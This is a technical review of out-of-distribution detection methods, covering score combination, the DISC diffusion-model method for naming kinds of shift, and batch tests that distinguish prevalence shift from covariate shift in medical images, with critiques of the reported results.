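Other methods use the vector of scores differently. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection by Combining Existing Post-hoc Methods* (2024) also shows that a plot of two scores can separate ID from OOD images better than either score alone. But its detectors must be monotone, meaning that raising one score while the others stay fixed can never turn a flagged image into an accepted one. Such a detector could not flag an image because its Mahalanobis distance was unusually low. *Combine and Conquer* (2024) converts 14 scores to p-values and combines them much as Fisher's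 method does, with a correction for correlated tests.

### What the density discards

The mixture takes a vector as input but outputs a single number. In the two-score example, the points (−1.5, 1.5) and (1.5, −1.5) have the same density. If the first score is MSP and the second is the all-layer Mahalanobis distance, the first point is a confident prediction with unusual features, and the second is an uncertain prediction with typical features. BROAD contains groups of images that tend toward each of these combinations, as this table of AUROCs for the ViT shows.

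| Images | MSP | Mahalanobis, all layers | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes (iNaturalist) | 0.964 | 0.904 | 0.514 |
| Blur | 0.888 | 0.997 | 0.966 |
| Adversarial (PGD attack on the ViT) | 0.266 | 0.785 | 0.629 |
| Several labels | 0.719 | 0.261 | 0.612 |
| Synthetic (BigGAN) | 0.548 | 0.541 | 0.863 |

The adversarial images and the images with several labels show nearly opposite patterns on the first two scores. Blur and new classes raise both of those scores, but DICE responds strongly to blur and is near chance on the iNaturalist images. A blurred truck and a deer might therefore differ on DICE but score similarly on the other two. The AUROCs describe groups, so individual images may overlap much more than the table suggests. The pattern also depends on the network. On the ResNet-50, for example, DICE had an AUROC of 0.925 on iNaturalist and 0.978 on blur.

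To name the kind of shift, a system would have to keep the scores separate, including their direction, and have a record of the scores each kind produces on the network in use. An engineer with examples of each kind could fit a separate mixture to the scores of each, such as one for blurred images and another for new classes. The system would then assign a flagged image to the kind whose mixture gives its vector of scores the highest density, or leave it unnamed if all the densities were very low. The ten components of BROAD's mixture cannot identify the kind of shift because they describe groups of ordinary images.

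Guille-Escuret and colleagues avoided training on OOD examples so that the detector would not specialise in the shifts its designers expected. That is sensible for detection, but identifying the kind of shift requires some information about the alternatives, as the Gaussian example showed. BROAD tests only detection, while Jaziri and colleagues later tested whether scores can identify the OOD family.

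The all-layer Mahalanobis distance is an average, so information about which layer responded is lost even before the scores enter the mixture. In the plots in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, features from a ViT's earlier layers cluster by type of corruption, whereas in the last layer corrupted images largely overlap with ordinary ones. An earlier layer was the most useful for datasets of textures and corruptions, and the last layer was the most useful for renditions. That paper's detector also averages the layers' scores, but an operator could keep them separate.

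Keeping more scores helps only if the network's features contain the relevant information. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) applied BROAD's approach to networks that predict physical properties of materials. They tested 15 detectors on 15 shifts, such as a group of nitrides or of cubic crystals left out of training, and no detector had an average AUROC above 0.531. They then trained a linear classifier on the features, using labelled ID and OOD examples. In some settings it separated the two almost perfectly, but its median AUROC was 0.500. Where even this classifier does no better than chance, more scores computed from the same features are unlikely to identify the shift, and the network would have to learn different features.

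## DISC: naming the shift from a diffusion model's errors

Jaziri and colleagues tried to identify the source of images that a detector had flagged. They first used single scores, then DISC, which keeps dozens of separate measurements of each image.

### Naming the family from a single score

The DISC paper uses two classifiers, one trained on CIFAR-10 and one on ImageNet, and describes five OOD families for each. For CIFAR-10, three of the families are CIFAR-10 images altered by a one-step adversarial attack, a left-to-right flip, or a black patch over up to a fifth of the image. The other two are butterfly photographs and MNIST's handwritten digits. For ImageNet, the families are difficult photographs of known classes (ImageNet-A), new classes (ImageNet-O), corrupted photographs (ImageNet-C), CIFAR-10 and MNIST.

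On CIFAR-10, histograms of the scores show every family shifted away from the ordinary pictures, but the families overlap heavily. Every detector also puts them in much the same order, with attacked and flipped pictures closest to ordinary ones and butterflies and digits furthest away.

To measure the overlap, Jaziri and colleagues tried to recover an image's family from its score in two ways. In one, they used k-means to sort the images into a fixed number of clusters without labels, then matched clusters to families in whichever way gave the highest accuracy. In the other, they trained a small neural network on labelled examples from each family.

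Classifiers trained on a single score named the correct CIFAR-10 family 32% to 53% of the time. Guessing would give 20% if the five families are equally common. The scores therefore contain some information about the source, mainly because some families lie further from the training data than others. On ImageNet the range was 17% to 23%, which looks no better than guessing.

But the ImageNet test probably had more than five families. Some of the K-means accuracies were below 20%, the lowest at 17.6%. With five clusters and five families, the average accuracy over all possible matchings is exactly 20%, so the best matching can't do worse than that on the images used to choose it. The AUROCs also suggest there were more than five. The Mahalanobis score's average in the main results is 0.640, which is its mean over the eight shifted sets in the appendix. Its mean over the five families named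 with the results would be 0.610. The three extra sets are butterflies, flipped ImageNet pictures and ImageNet pictures with a black patch.

Eight families would also fit the accuracy of the energy score. If each family's energies are bell-shaped with the same spread, the AUROCs in the appendix imply that the best possible rule would identify the correct family for 41% of images with five equally common families, and 26% with eight. The trained network reached 23.5%. With eight families, guessing would be right 12.5% of the time, so the single scores on ImageNet would contain a little information instead of none.

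### Earlier detectors that measured several errors

DISC uses a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images. Several earlier detectors took multiple measurements from such a model but merged them before producing an output.

Some out-of-distribution detectors score an image by how badly a model reconstructs it. The older version uses an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image into a narrow layer and then rebuilds it. Unfamiliar images should come out worse, but the result depends on the width of that layer. If it is too narrow, the network rebuilds even its training images badly, and if it is too wide, the network can copy anything. *Denoising diffusion models for out-of-distribution detection* (Graham, Nachev and colleagues, 2022) replaces the narrow layer with noise. A little noise leaves most of the image for the model to work from, while full noise leaves nothing,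 so the model generates a new image. Changing the amount of noise therefore has the same effect as changing the layer's width, but without training a new model.

They reconstructed each image from 100 noise levels and compared the result with the original in two ways. Pixel error is the average squared difference between pixel values. Perceptual distance, or LPIPS, is the distance between the features that a pretrained network computes for the two images. That makes 200 numbers per image. They expressed each one in standard deviations from its average on ordinary images, then averaged all 200. These are the AUROCs for a model trained on CIFAR-10:

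| Measurements | House numbers | Celebrity faces |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | 0.402 | 0.703 |
| Perceptual distance | 0.985 | 0.505 |
| Both, averaged | 0.979 | 0.685 |

House numbers have slightly low pixel errors, perhaps because smooth images are easy to rebuild, but their perceptual distances are high. The faces show the reverse pattern. Someone who kept the two measurements separate could use this difference to guess whether a flagged image showed a face or a house number. The average of the two flags both kinds of image, one much better than the other, but doesn't show which measurement was high.

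Graham and colleagues found, however, that averaging the 200 numbers usually gave better detection than fitting a Gaussian mixture or a support vector machine to them. They suspect that these more flexible models fitted the noise in the measurements.

Mahmood, Oliva and Styner (2020), in *Multiscale Score Matching for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, had already explained why one noise level is not enough. Their statistic is the length of the gradient of the log-density, which is large where a small change to the image would make it much more likely. In their one-dimensional example, nearly all the data lie around 10, with a small isolated bump in the density around 50. The gradient is zero at the top of the bump, so an outlier there looks ordinary. Adding noise smooths the density, and with enough noise the bump disappears into the slope leading toward 10, which gives the outlier a clear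 gradient. But that much noise also makes outliers around 30, nearer the data, hard to tell from ordinary points, so less noise works better for them.

The method computes the gradient's length at ten noise levels. With a model trained on images of clothing, the lengths at the lowest level were about the same for handwritten digits as for clothing, but clothing, digits and CIFAR-10 pictures tended to separate in a plot of all ten lengths. The method then fits a density to the ten lengths, or measures the distance to the nearest training examples, and outputs the result as a single score.

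DiffPath, the detector in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* that recognised sign-flipped pictures, does something similar with six numbers. It adds up the first, second and third powers of the noise that a diffusion model predicts, and of the rate at which that prediction changes from step to step, then fits a Gaussian mixture to the six sums. Using six numbers instead of one raised the average AUROC over 12 pairs of datasets from 0.806 to 0.850, for a model trained on ImageNet. But it lowered the AUROC for CIFAR-10 against house numbers from 0.965 to 0.856.

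### How DISC builds its vector

For each noise level $\sigma$, DISC adds random noise to an image $x$ to get a noisy version $x_\sigma$. The diffusion model then estimates the clean image, $D_\sigma(x_\sigma)$. DISC compares the two images using several measures, repeats this at other noise levels, and keeps every result. If $d^{(m)}$ is the $m$-th measure, one entry of the vector is

$$\phi^{(m)}_\sigma(x) = d^{(m)}\big(x_\sigma,\, D_\sigma(x_\sigma)\big),$$

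and the whole vector, for $M$ measures and $N$ noise levels, is

$$s(x) = \big[\phi^{(1)}_{\sigma_1}(x), \dots, \phi^{(M)}_{\sigma_1}(x),\; \dots,\; \phi^{(1)}_{\sigma_N}(x), \dots, \phi^{(M)}_{\sigma_N}(x)\big]^\top.$$

DISC uses 20 noise levels for CIFAR-10 and 10 for ImageNet. The main measures for images are these:

| Measure | What it captures |
|---|---|
| Pixel error | The average squared difference between pixel values |
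| Structural similarity (SSIM) | Agreement in brightness, contrast and pattern within small windows |
| Perceptual distance (LPIPS) | The distance between the two images' features in a pretrained network |
| Local complexity | How unstable a network's internal activations are when the noisy image changes slightly |
| Texture (local binary patterns) | The difference between two histograms that record which neighbours of each pixel are brighter than it |
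| Wavelets | The difference between two histograms of detail at a given scale and orientation |

For texture and wavelets, DISC measures the difference between the histograms $h$ and $\hat h$ with the KL divergence, $\sum_k h_k \log(h_k / \hat h_k)$.

The measures respond to different errors. Suppose a reconstruction is 0.1 too bright at every pixel. The pixel error is 0.01, but the texture histogram doesn't change, because the same neighbours are still brighter than each pixel. If the pixels are instead alternately 0.1 too bright and 0.1 too dark, in a chessboard pattern, the pixel error is again 0.01, but in a smooth region the texture changes almost everywhere.

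The paper describes the comparison in two ways. The main text compares the noisy image with the denoised one, as in the formula above, while the appendix compares the original image with its reconstruction. The two versions measure different things. By a result called Tweedie's formula, a perfect denoiser satisfies

$$D_\sigma(x_\sigma) = x_\sigma + \sigma^2 \nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma),$$

where $p_\sigma$ is the density of the noisy images. The squared difference between the noisy and denoised images is therefore $\sigma^4 \lVert \nabla \log p_\sigma(x_\sigma) \rVert^2$. In the main text's version, then, the pixel error is essentially the gradient length that Mahmood and colleagues used, squared and rescaled. In the appendix's version it is the pixel error of Graham and colleagues. In both cases the additions are the other measures and the decision to keep them separate.

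DISC still has to produce one number for ordinary detection, so Jaziri and colleagues fit an isolation forest to the vectors of ordinary images. An isolation forest repeatedly splits the data at random and scores an input as unusual if a few splits are enough to separate it from the rest. To name the family, they apply K-means and a trained network to the whole vector, as they did with the single scores.

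### DISC against the joined scores

A vector of many numbers has an advantage over a single score wherever the numbers come from, so Jaziri and colleagues added a control that joins the outputs of ten existing detectors into one vector. The table gives the AUROC for detection and the percentage of images whose family each method named correctly.

| Method | CIFAR-10: AUROC | K-means | Trained | ImageNet: AUROC | K-means | Trained |
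|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 0.826 | 35.5% | 37.6% | 0.502 | 19.2% | 20.2% |
| Energy | 0.819 | 41.6% | 43.1% | 0.506 | 23.3% | 23.5% |
| Mahalanobis | 0.842 | 49.4% | 49.6% | 0.640 | 18.7% | 19.0% |
| Mahalanobis with ODIN | 0.838 | 48.6% | 52.9% | 0.653 | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Ten scores joined | – | 49.1% | 70.8% | – | 23.4% | 33.7% |
| Diffusion, pixel error only | 0.753 | 39.7% | 38.2% | 0.650 | 32.8% | 39.1% |
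| DISC | 0.826 | 51.2% | 71.3% | 0.740 | 47.8% | 62.0% |

On CIFAR-10, the best single score identified the shift family with a trained accuracy of 52.9%. Combining the ten existing scores raised this to 70.8%. DISC reached 71.3%, but each figure varied by about 1.8 points between runs, so DISC and the combined scores are tied. The gain from combining scores is the paper's best evidence against relying on one score, and it doesn't depend on diffusion models.

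That gain depended on the labels. Under K-means, which does not use labels, the joined scores did no better than the Mahalanobis distance alone. The vector contained the information needed to tell the families apart, but the families did not form clusters that the algorithm could find.

On ImageNet, DISC reached 62.0%, compared with 33.7% for the joined scores. Even the diffusion model's pixel error, measured at all noise levels, beat all ten joined scores.

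DISC is less impressive as a plain detector. On CIFAR-10, the Mahalanobis distance had a higher AUROC than DISC (0.842 against 0.826). On ImageNet, DISC had the highest average AUROC, but mainly because of sets that look very different from ImageNet, such as digits (0.989) and butterflies (0.939). Its AUROC was 0.658 for new classes and only 0.557 for corrupted photographs. An operator who relied on DISC's isolation forest to flag shifted images would miss many blurred trucks, and the rest of the vector would help only if something else flagged them.

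The isolation forest also dilutes the best measurements. For ImageNet pictures with a black patch, texture alone had an AUROC of 0.898, compared with 0.767 for the whole vector. For CIFAR-10 pictures under the ImageNet model, the figures were 0.956 and 0.801.

### More measures or more noise levels

DISC's vector contains several measures taken at several noise levels, and two sets of ablations on ImageNet help show whether the measures or the levels matter more. Jaziri and colleagues kept a single measure at every noise level in one set, and kept all the measures but used fewer levels in the other.

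| Measures | Noise levels | Trained accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pixel error | All | 39.1% |
| Perceptual distance | All | 41.7% |
| Local complexity | All | 48.8% |
| Structural similarity | All | 50.3% |
| All | Best single level | 56.8% |
| All | Early half | 58.0% |
| All | Late half | 59.9% |
| All | All | 60.6% |

Most of the benefit came from comparing the images in several ways. Using all the measures at one noise level worked better than using any single measure at every level. Going from the best single level to all measures at all levels added 3.8 points, while going from the best single measure to that full set added more than ten. Jaziri and colleagues argue that the change in errors across noise levels contains important information, and the full set did give the best result.

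No single measure was essential. Leaving out wavelets lowered the trained accuracy the most, from 62.0% to 58.7%, while leaving out local complexity lowered it by only 0.3 points. Structural similarity was the best measure by itself, but the vector without it still reached 59.6%, and K-means did slightly better without it. The measures must overlap a good deal, so using fewer of them would save compute and probably work nearly as well.

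Other choices may also work better. On texture, for example, the trained network reached 37.7% with the KL divergence and 45.8% with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric alternative. Jaziri and colleagues use KL throughout because it is stable across noise levels.

The paper's figures are inconsistent. DISC's trained accuracy on ImageNet is 62.0% in the main results, 60.6% in the test of noise levels, 62.5% in the appendix's discussion of single measures and 72.1% in its comparison of divergences. Its K-means accuracy is 47.8% or 49.1%, and its average AUROC is 0.740 or 0.728. In the comparison of divergences, the results for brightness histograms and for texture are identical to four decimal places in every row they share, so one set is probably a copying error. The large gap between DISC and the joined scores on ImageNet still holds, but differences of two or three points between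 versions of DISC are hard to trust.

### What 62% accuracy can mean

An accuracy of 62% in naming the family does not show that a classifier can tell corruptions from new classes. Suppose a classifier recognises MNIST and CIFAR-10 perfectly but guesses among the three ImageNet families (difficult photographs, new classes and corruptions). If all five families are equally common, it is right 60% of the time, with 40% from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and 20% from lucky guesses.

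The calculation gives almost the same result with eight families. A classifier that recognises digits, CIFAR-10, butterflies and black patches, and guesses among the other four, gets 4/8 plus 1/8, or 62.5%. DISC's detection results make this plausible, since its AUROC was at least 0.767 for each of those first four sets and at most 0.658 for each of the others. The real classifier surely makes some mistakes on the easy families and does somewhat better than guessing on the hard ones, but the overall accuracy doesn't show how its errors are split between them. A table of which families it confuses with which would show this. The operator with blurred trucks and deer would most need the entries for corruptions and new classes.

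Some of the families also have distinctive features unrelated to the kind of shift. MNIST digits are grey. Jaziri and colleagues shrank the ImageNet photographs to the 64-pixel width that the ImageNet diffusion model takes, but they had to enlarge the CIFAR-10 pictures, which are only 32 pixels wide, and enlarging an image blurs it slightly.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection with a Single Unconditional Diffusion Model* shows how much resizing can affect a detector's results. When the researchers enlarged CIFAR-10 pictures and shrank photographs of celebrity faces to the same size, their detector, DiffPath, separated the two sets with an AUROC of 0.999. When they first shrank the faces to 32 pixels and then enlarged both sets, the AUROC fell to 0.502, because the detector had been separating the sets by blur.

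DISC's results for CIFAR-10 fit the same explanation. Enlarging an image directly changes its texture, and texture had an AUROC of 0.956 for these pictures, compared with 0.558 for pixel error and 0.498 for structural similarity. The results don't prove the explanation, because CIFAR-10 pictures may differ in texture for other reasons. Shrinking the ImageNet photographs to 32 pixels and enlarging them again would test it.

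Lee and Kang found that detectors fitted to classifier features had a similar problem, because the detectors learned to recognise particular datasets. DISC's network is trained on labelled examples of every family it is tested on, and it must assign any unfamiliar kind of input to one of those families. A better test of whether the vector describes kinds of shift would train the network on some corruptions and some new classes, then measure how well it sorts other corruptions and other new classes into those two groups.

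Jaziri and colleagues could reply that they chose such fine families on purpose, which is a fair defence where the operator knows the likely faults. An operator who has collected pictures from a loose camera and from a wet lens needs only a method that recognises those two sources again, and DISC might do that well. It helps less with an unknown animal, because nobody has collected examples of it.

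K-means needs no labelled training examples, but someone still has to specify the number of families and work out what each cluster contains. Without labels, DISC reached 51.2% on CIFAR-10, slightly above the 49.4% for the Mahalanobis distance alone.

Flipped pictures are an odd choice of family, because a truck facing left is as ordinary as one facing right and the operator has nothing to repair. In the tests by Graham and colleagues, every method had an AUROC between 0.499 and 0.505 on flipped CIFAR-10 pictures, and DISC had 0.507 on flipped ImageNet pictures. Including the flipped pictures lowers DISC's average AUROC on ImageNet but slightly raises the averages of energy and MSP, which scored about 0.56 on them. In the naming test, a classifier could learn to call an image "flipped" whenever it looks ordinary, so part of its score would come from recognising that there is no shift.

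The comparison on ImageNet may also be unfair to the existing detectors. Jaziri and colleagues describe shrinking all ImageNet images to 64×64 pixels and using a pretrained ResNet-50 without further training. Such a network is normally trained on images more than three times as wide, so all the images it saw may have been unlike its training data. Its scores suggest that something went wrong. The energy score had an AUROC of 0.154 for CIFAR-10, so it ranked CIFAR-10 images as more familiar than ImageNet images about 85% of the time. Energy, MSP and several related scores averaged close to 0.5 over all the sets.

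On CIFAR-10, where the classifier received images of the size it was trained on, the joined scores matched DISC. So part of DISC's lead on ImageNet may come from giving the ResNet-50 smaller images than it was trained on. Repeating the experiment with full-sized photographs for the ResNet-50 would show how much.

The control vector is also shorter than DISC's. It contains ten scores, several of them closely related, such as MSP and the entropy of the same probabilities. DISC's vector has around 60 entries for ImageNet and 120 for CIFAR-10, if each of the six measures gives one number per noise level. A stronger control would take as many numbers from the classifier, for example a Mahalanobis distance from each layer. BROAD's mixture already used some of that information, but only to produce one score.

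### Tables of numbers and the cost of computing

Jaziri and colleagues also applied DISC to tabular data, in which each input is a row of numbers such as medical measurements. Tabular data has no texture, so they measured squared error and whether the reconstruction keeps the order of the values. If the true row is (3, 4, 9), reconstructions of (2, 5, 9) and (4, 3, 9) have the same squared error, but only the second reverses the order of the first two values.

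On datasets from ADBench, a benchmark for finding anomalies, DISC had an average AUROC of 0.860, compared with 0.765 for the best method that did not use a diffusion model. An isolation forest on the squared errors alone reached 0.850, so most of that gain did not depend on the second measure. Using the squared error directly as the score gave 0.641. In plots from the experiments, artificial anomalies form groups apart from the real ones, but the plots don't measure how accurately anyone could name the source of a single row.

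Diffusion detectors vary widely in how much computation they need. DiffPath runs the diffusion model ten times per image, while the method of Graham and colleagues runs it 5,050 times, because it reconstructs each image from 100 starting noise levels and higher levels take more steps. Using only 13 levels reduced this to 637 runs and lowered the AUROC by about 0.015 on average. Graham and colleagues considered the full method suitable for medical images, where a result within minutes may be soon enough, but not for self-driving cars.

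DISC uses a sampler with 10 to 20 steps. If it denoises once at each noise level, it needs about one model run per level. If it reconstructs fully from each of 20 levels, as the appendix seems to imply, it needs 1 + 2 + … + 20 = 210 runs. It must also compute the measures, two of which use their own neural networks. Since one noise level gave most of the accuracy, a version that uses much less compute seems possible.

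### Diffusion detectors in 2026

Most of the other diffusion detectors published in 2026 output a single score and aim to improve detection or reduce computation. *EigenScore* (Shoushtari, 2026) measures the model's uncertainty about the clean image behind a noisy one, and reports an AUROC up to 2% higher than the best earlier method. *SCOPED* (Barkley, 2026) obtains competitive results with little computation.

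*DUO* (2026) combines two statistics, a reconstruction error and a measure of the model's sensitivity. On recorded movements of simulated robots, it detected random behaviour almost perfectly, but it was near chance at distinguishing a half-trained controller's behaviour from recordings that already contained similar behaviour.

Two other methods produce information that could help an operator interpret an alert. *GEPC*, presented at ICML 2026, checks whether a diffusion model's predictions flip, rotate and shift along with the image. It produces an anomaly score and a map of where the predictions fail to change with the image. The map might help distinguish a black patch, which affects one region, from blur, which affects the whole image, but it would not identify a deer by itself.

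*Tippett-minimum Fusion of Representation-space Diffusion Models* (2026) fits diffusion models to the features of several pretrained networks and uses only in-distribution data to determine which kinds of shift each network is sensitive to. It combines the detectors by taking a minimum, which, unlike an average, always comes from a single detector. A system that recorded which detector produced the minimum would have a clue to the kind of shift.

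The closest approach to naming a shift with only two numbers comes from outside diffusion models. *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators* (2026) separately measures changes in the inputs and changes in the rule linking inputs to labels. Plotting one against the other placed four constructed types of shift in four different quadrants. Another test swapped two easily confused labels in a region containing 22% of the data. The inputs stayed the same, so no monitor of inputs alone could detect the change, but the second statistic detected it at nine standard deviations. However, the method compares whole datasets and needs labels for both, so it could not be used on a single flagged picture.

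## Identifying the shift in a batch of medical images

Most of the methods above judge one input at a time. A hospital that uses a classifier can instead collect a few hundred recent images and compare them with a reference set of images on which it has already checked the classifier. The comparison can reveal changes too small to detect in any one image. It can also reveal a shift in which every image is ordinary and only the proportions of different kinds of image have changed.

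### Ordinary images in new proportions

Suppose a classifier looks for pneumonia in chest X-rays, and 10% of the patients in the reference set have pneumonia. During an outbreak, this rises to 30%, but the scanner is the same, and the X-rays of sick and healthy patients look just like those of their counterparts in the reference set. A detector that scores each image separately can barely distinguish the new images from the reference images. Even if it scored every sick patient higher than every healthy one, its AUROC for new images against reference images would be only 0.5 + (0.3 − 0.1)/2 = 0.60.

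Now suppose the classifier flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. It flagged 17% of the reference images and flags 31% of the new ones, so a batch of 500 has about 155 flags instead of 85. Chance would typically move the count by about eight, so the change is obvious.

Koch, Baumgartner and Berens (2024), in *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms*, make the same point about hidden subgroups. A classifier tested on a mixed population may be used in a hospital that mostly serves one part of it. Outlier detectors miss this change because each image resembles some of the original data. The change can still matter, since the paper's classifier for diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, detected between 50% and 79% of the cases that needed referral, depending on the patients' ethnicity.

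Subtler changes take more images to detect. The best of these tests trains a second classifier to tell new images from old ones. It detected a shift toward lower-quality images of a kind already in the original data in 14% of trials with 10 test images, 81% with 100 and all trials with 500. A change in the ratio of men to women, which people cannot see in a retinal image, required 30,000 training images for a detection rate of 79%.

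### Prevalence shift, covariate shift and their remedies

In *Causality matters in medical imaging* (2019), Castro, Walker and Glocker start from what causes what. When the label is a confirmed diagnosis, the disease causes the appearance of the image, so it makes sense to write

$$P(X, Y) = P(Y)\,P(X \mid Y),$$

where $X$ is the image and $Y$ the diagnosis. Prevalence shift changes $P(Y)$, the frequency of each diagnosis, and leaves $P(X \mid Y)$ alone. A new scanner does the reverse, because it changes how both sick and healthy patients look without making anyone ill. In a mixed shift, both factors change.

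Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, developed a method that tries to tell these three cases apart without any labels for the new images. They use "covariate shift" for new scanners and for changes in the patient population, such as its sex ratio. (One version of the paper states that prevalence shift preserves $P(Y \mid X)$. That is a slip for $P(X \mid Y)$, which the published version corrects.)

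The distinction matters because the remedy for one shift can do harm under another. If only the prevalence has changed, a hospital can correct the classifier's probabilities $p(i \mid x)$ with Bayes' rule:

$$q(i \mid x) = \frac{w_i\, p(i \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p(j \mid x)}, \qquad w_i = \frac{P_{\text{test}}(Y = i)}{P_{\text{ref}}(Y = i)}.$$

In the outbreak, $w$ is 0.3/0.1 = 3 for pneumonia and 0.7/0.9 = 0.78 for healthy patients. If the classifier gave an X-ray a 25% probability of pneumonia, that probability now rises to 56%, which is right if pneumonia has become more common.

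But a new scanner could produce the same number of flags. If it made the classifier flag 26% of healthy patients instead of 10%, with the prevalence still at 10%, the total would again be 31%. Raising the probabilities would then make the false alarms worse. Roschewitz and colleagues tested this correction on PadChest, a Spanish collection of chest X-rays. When they raised the share of pneumonia from 3% to 20%, the correction restored the accuracy of the probabilities. When they changed the mix of scanners instead, the correction made the probabilities much less accurate, and when they changed both, it did not restore their accuracy.

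The opposite mistake is just as possible. *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification* (Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues, 2023) corrects for a new scanner by adjusting the classifier's predictions until their distribution matches the one from the reference scanner. For one mammography scanner, this raised Youden's index (sensitivity plus specificity minus one) from 0.295 to 0.651. The proportion of images with cancer was similar across the study's scanners, between 1.8% and 2.5%.

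During the outbreak, the same correction would bring the share of flagged images back to 17%. In a batch of 500 with 150 sick patients, the classifier would then flag 85 images, so it would miss at least 65 of the sick patients. Without the correction, it would miss about 30.

### How the method compares two batches

The method needs a labelled reference set and an unlabelled batch of new images. It describes each image using the class probabilities from the hospital's own classifier and a feature vector from a separate network trained on images without labels. A network trained to find pneumonia gains little from recording which scanner took the picture, so it keeps less of this general information than one trained without labels. The method reduces the feature vectors to their 32 main directions of variation.

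It runs a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test on the probabilities for each class. The test measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, which is the largest difference in the share of images below any given threshold. In the outbreak, the gap at the classifier's own threshold is 0.31 − 0.17 = 0.14.

For the features, it uses the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). Let $z$ stand for features from the reference set and $z'$ for features from the new batch, and let $k$ be a measure of similarity that falls from 1 toward 0 as two vectors move apart. Then

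$$\text{MMD}^2 = \operatorname{avg} k(z_i, z_j) + \operatorname{avg} k(z'_i, z'_j) - 2 \operatorname{avg} k(z_i, z'_j).$$

The first two averages each cover pairs of different images from one set, and the third covers pairs with one image from each set. If both sets come from the same distribution, images are as similar across the sets as within them, and the result is close to zero. Shuffling the images between the sets many times and recomputing the result each time shows how large a value chance could produce.

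With two classes there are three p-values, two from the outputs and one from the features. The Bonferroni correction for multiple tests divides the 5% significance level by three, so detecting a shift requires at least one p-value below about 1.7%. With 2,000 reference images and 500 new ones, this requires a Kolmogorov–Smirnov gap of about 0.08, which the outbreak exceeds. With 100 new images it requires about 0.16, so a gap of 0.14 would not be enough.

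### From an alarm to a label

If any test is significant, the method estimates how common each class is in the new batch. A rough version of this step starts from the 31% of images that the classifier flags. The classifier flags 10% of healthy patients and 80% of sick ones, so the estimated prevalence is (0.31 − 0.10)/(0.80 − 0.10) = 30%.

Roschewitz and colleagues use a more refined estimator that works with the full probabilities. Under a pure prevalence shift, the density of the new images is

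$$p_{\text{test}}(x) = p_{\text{ref}}(x) \sum_j w_j\, p(j \mid x).$$

Dividing each new image's probabilities by that sum therefore undoes the shift, and their average over the $m$ new images should equal the old class frequencies:

$$\frac1m \sum_{x} \frac{p(i \mid x)}{\sum_j w_j\, p(j \mid x)} \approx P_{\text{ref}}(Y = i).$$

The estimator finds the weights $w$ that come closest to satisfying this for every class. If the classifier were perfect, the equation for pneumonia in the outbreak would be $0.3/w = 0.1$, which gives $w = 3$ and a new prevalence of 3 × 10% = 30%.

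The method then resamples the reference set to match the estimated prevalence and repeats the comparisons. If the resampled images look like the new batch, a change in prevalence is enough to explain the alarm. Otherwise, the images have changed, and the method uses the outputs to determine whether prevalence changed too.

| Do the features still differ? | Did the outputs differ before the adjustment but not after? | Label |
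|---|---|---|
| No | Not needed | Prevalence shift |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed shift |
| Yes | No | Covariate shift |

### Accuracy on X-rays, mammograms and retinal images

Roschewitz and colleagues tested the method on chest X-rays for pneumonia, retinal images for diabetic retinopathy, and mammograms sorted into four classes of breast density. The mammograms came from EMBED, an American collection, and the retinal images from three datasets covering France, India and the United States. The five types of shift were a change in prevalence, a change in the balance of male and female patients, a change in how the images were taken, and a change in prevalence combined with either of the other two. The researchers created these shifts by choosing which real images to include, and repeated each test 200 times with new random samples.

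They began with plain detection. These are the detection rates for batches of 1,000 PadChest X-rays, as Roschewitz and colleagues gave them in their reply to the paper's reviewers:

| Test | Prevalence | Sex ratio | Scanner mix | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier outputs | 100% | 5% | 75% | 60% |
| Features | 65% | 100% | 100% | 88% |

The test on outputs detected the changed sex ratio no more often than its false-alarm rate, and the test on features missed a third of the prevalence shifts. Running both tests raised the average detection rate to nearly 100%. Different single-image detectors also failed on different shifts, but this method keeps the two test results separate and uses the difference between them to label the shift.

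The published version, which Roschewitz and colleagues presented at the MICCAI conference in September 2025, gives the accuracy of those labels for batches of 500 images. For mammograms, the batch held 1,000 images, four from each of 250 examinations.

| Actual shift | Example | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | Pneumonia rises from 4% to 20% | 91% |
| Covariate | One scanner's share rises from 42% to 75% | 87% |
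| Sex ratio and prevalence | Women fall from 51% to 25%, pneumonia rises from 4% to 15% | 75% |

Accuracy was above 80% for every covariate shift tested. Subtle shifts needed more images than large ones. An earlier version of the paper reported more than 80% for all shifts and datasets at this batch size, while the published version reports 75% for the hardest case. The earlier version also included a second set of chest X-rays, from the Radiological Society of North America, which the published version omits.

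These accuracies apply only when a shift has occurred. When there was no shift, the method raised an alarm about 5% of the time, and somewhat more often on mammograms. A hospital that checked one batch a week would therefore investigate two or three false alarms a year, each labelled with a type of shift that had not occurred.

### How the labels can go wrong

The estimate of the new class balance assumes that sick and healthy patients look the way they did before. A mixed shift violates this assumption, which may be why mixed shifts were the hardest to identify.

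A change of scanner can also be mistaken for a mixed shift. Suppose that, with the scanner that makes the classifier flag 26% of healthy patients, the outputs for those patients look just like the outputs for sick ones. The estimated prevalence of pneumonia is then 30%. After the adjustment, the outputs match, but the features still differ because the scanner is new. The rule therefore labels this a mixed shift, although no more patients are ill than before. A reviewer of the MICCAI paper raised a similar concern, that a change in the outputs could reflect poor performance on unfamiliar data instead of a change in disease. Roschewitz and colleagues replied that this is why they also compare features. Comparing features shows that the images have changed, but it cannot show whether the prevalence has changed as well.

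The rule can also wrongly report a pure prevalence shift, because it treats the absence of a significant difference as evidence of one, and the adjustment can weaken the test. At a prevalence of 4%, 2,000 reference X-rays include only 80 pneumonia cases. If the method matches a prevalence of 30% by discarding healthy patients, as one version of the paper describes, about 267 reference images remain. The test may then miss a small change in the scanner mix.

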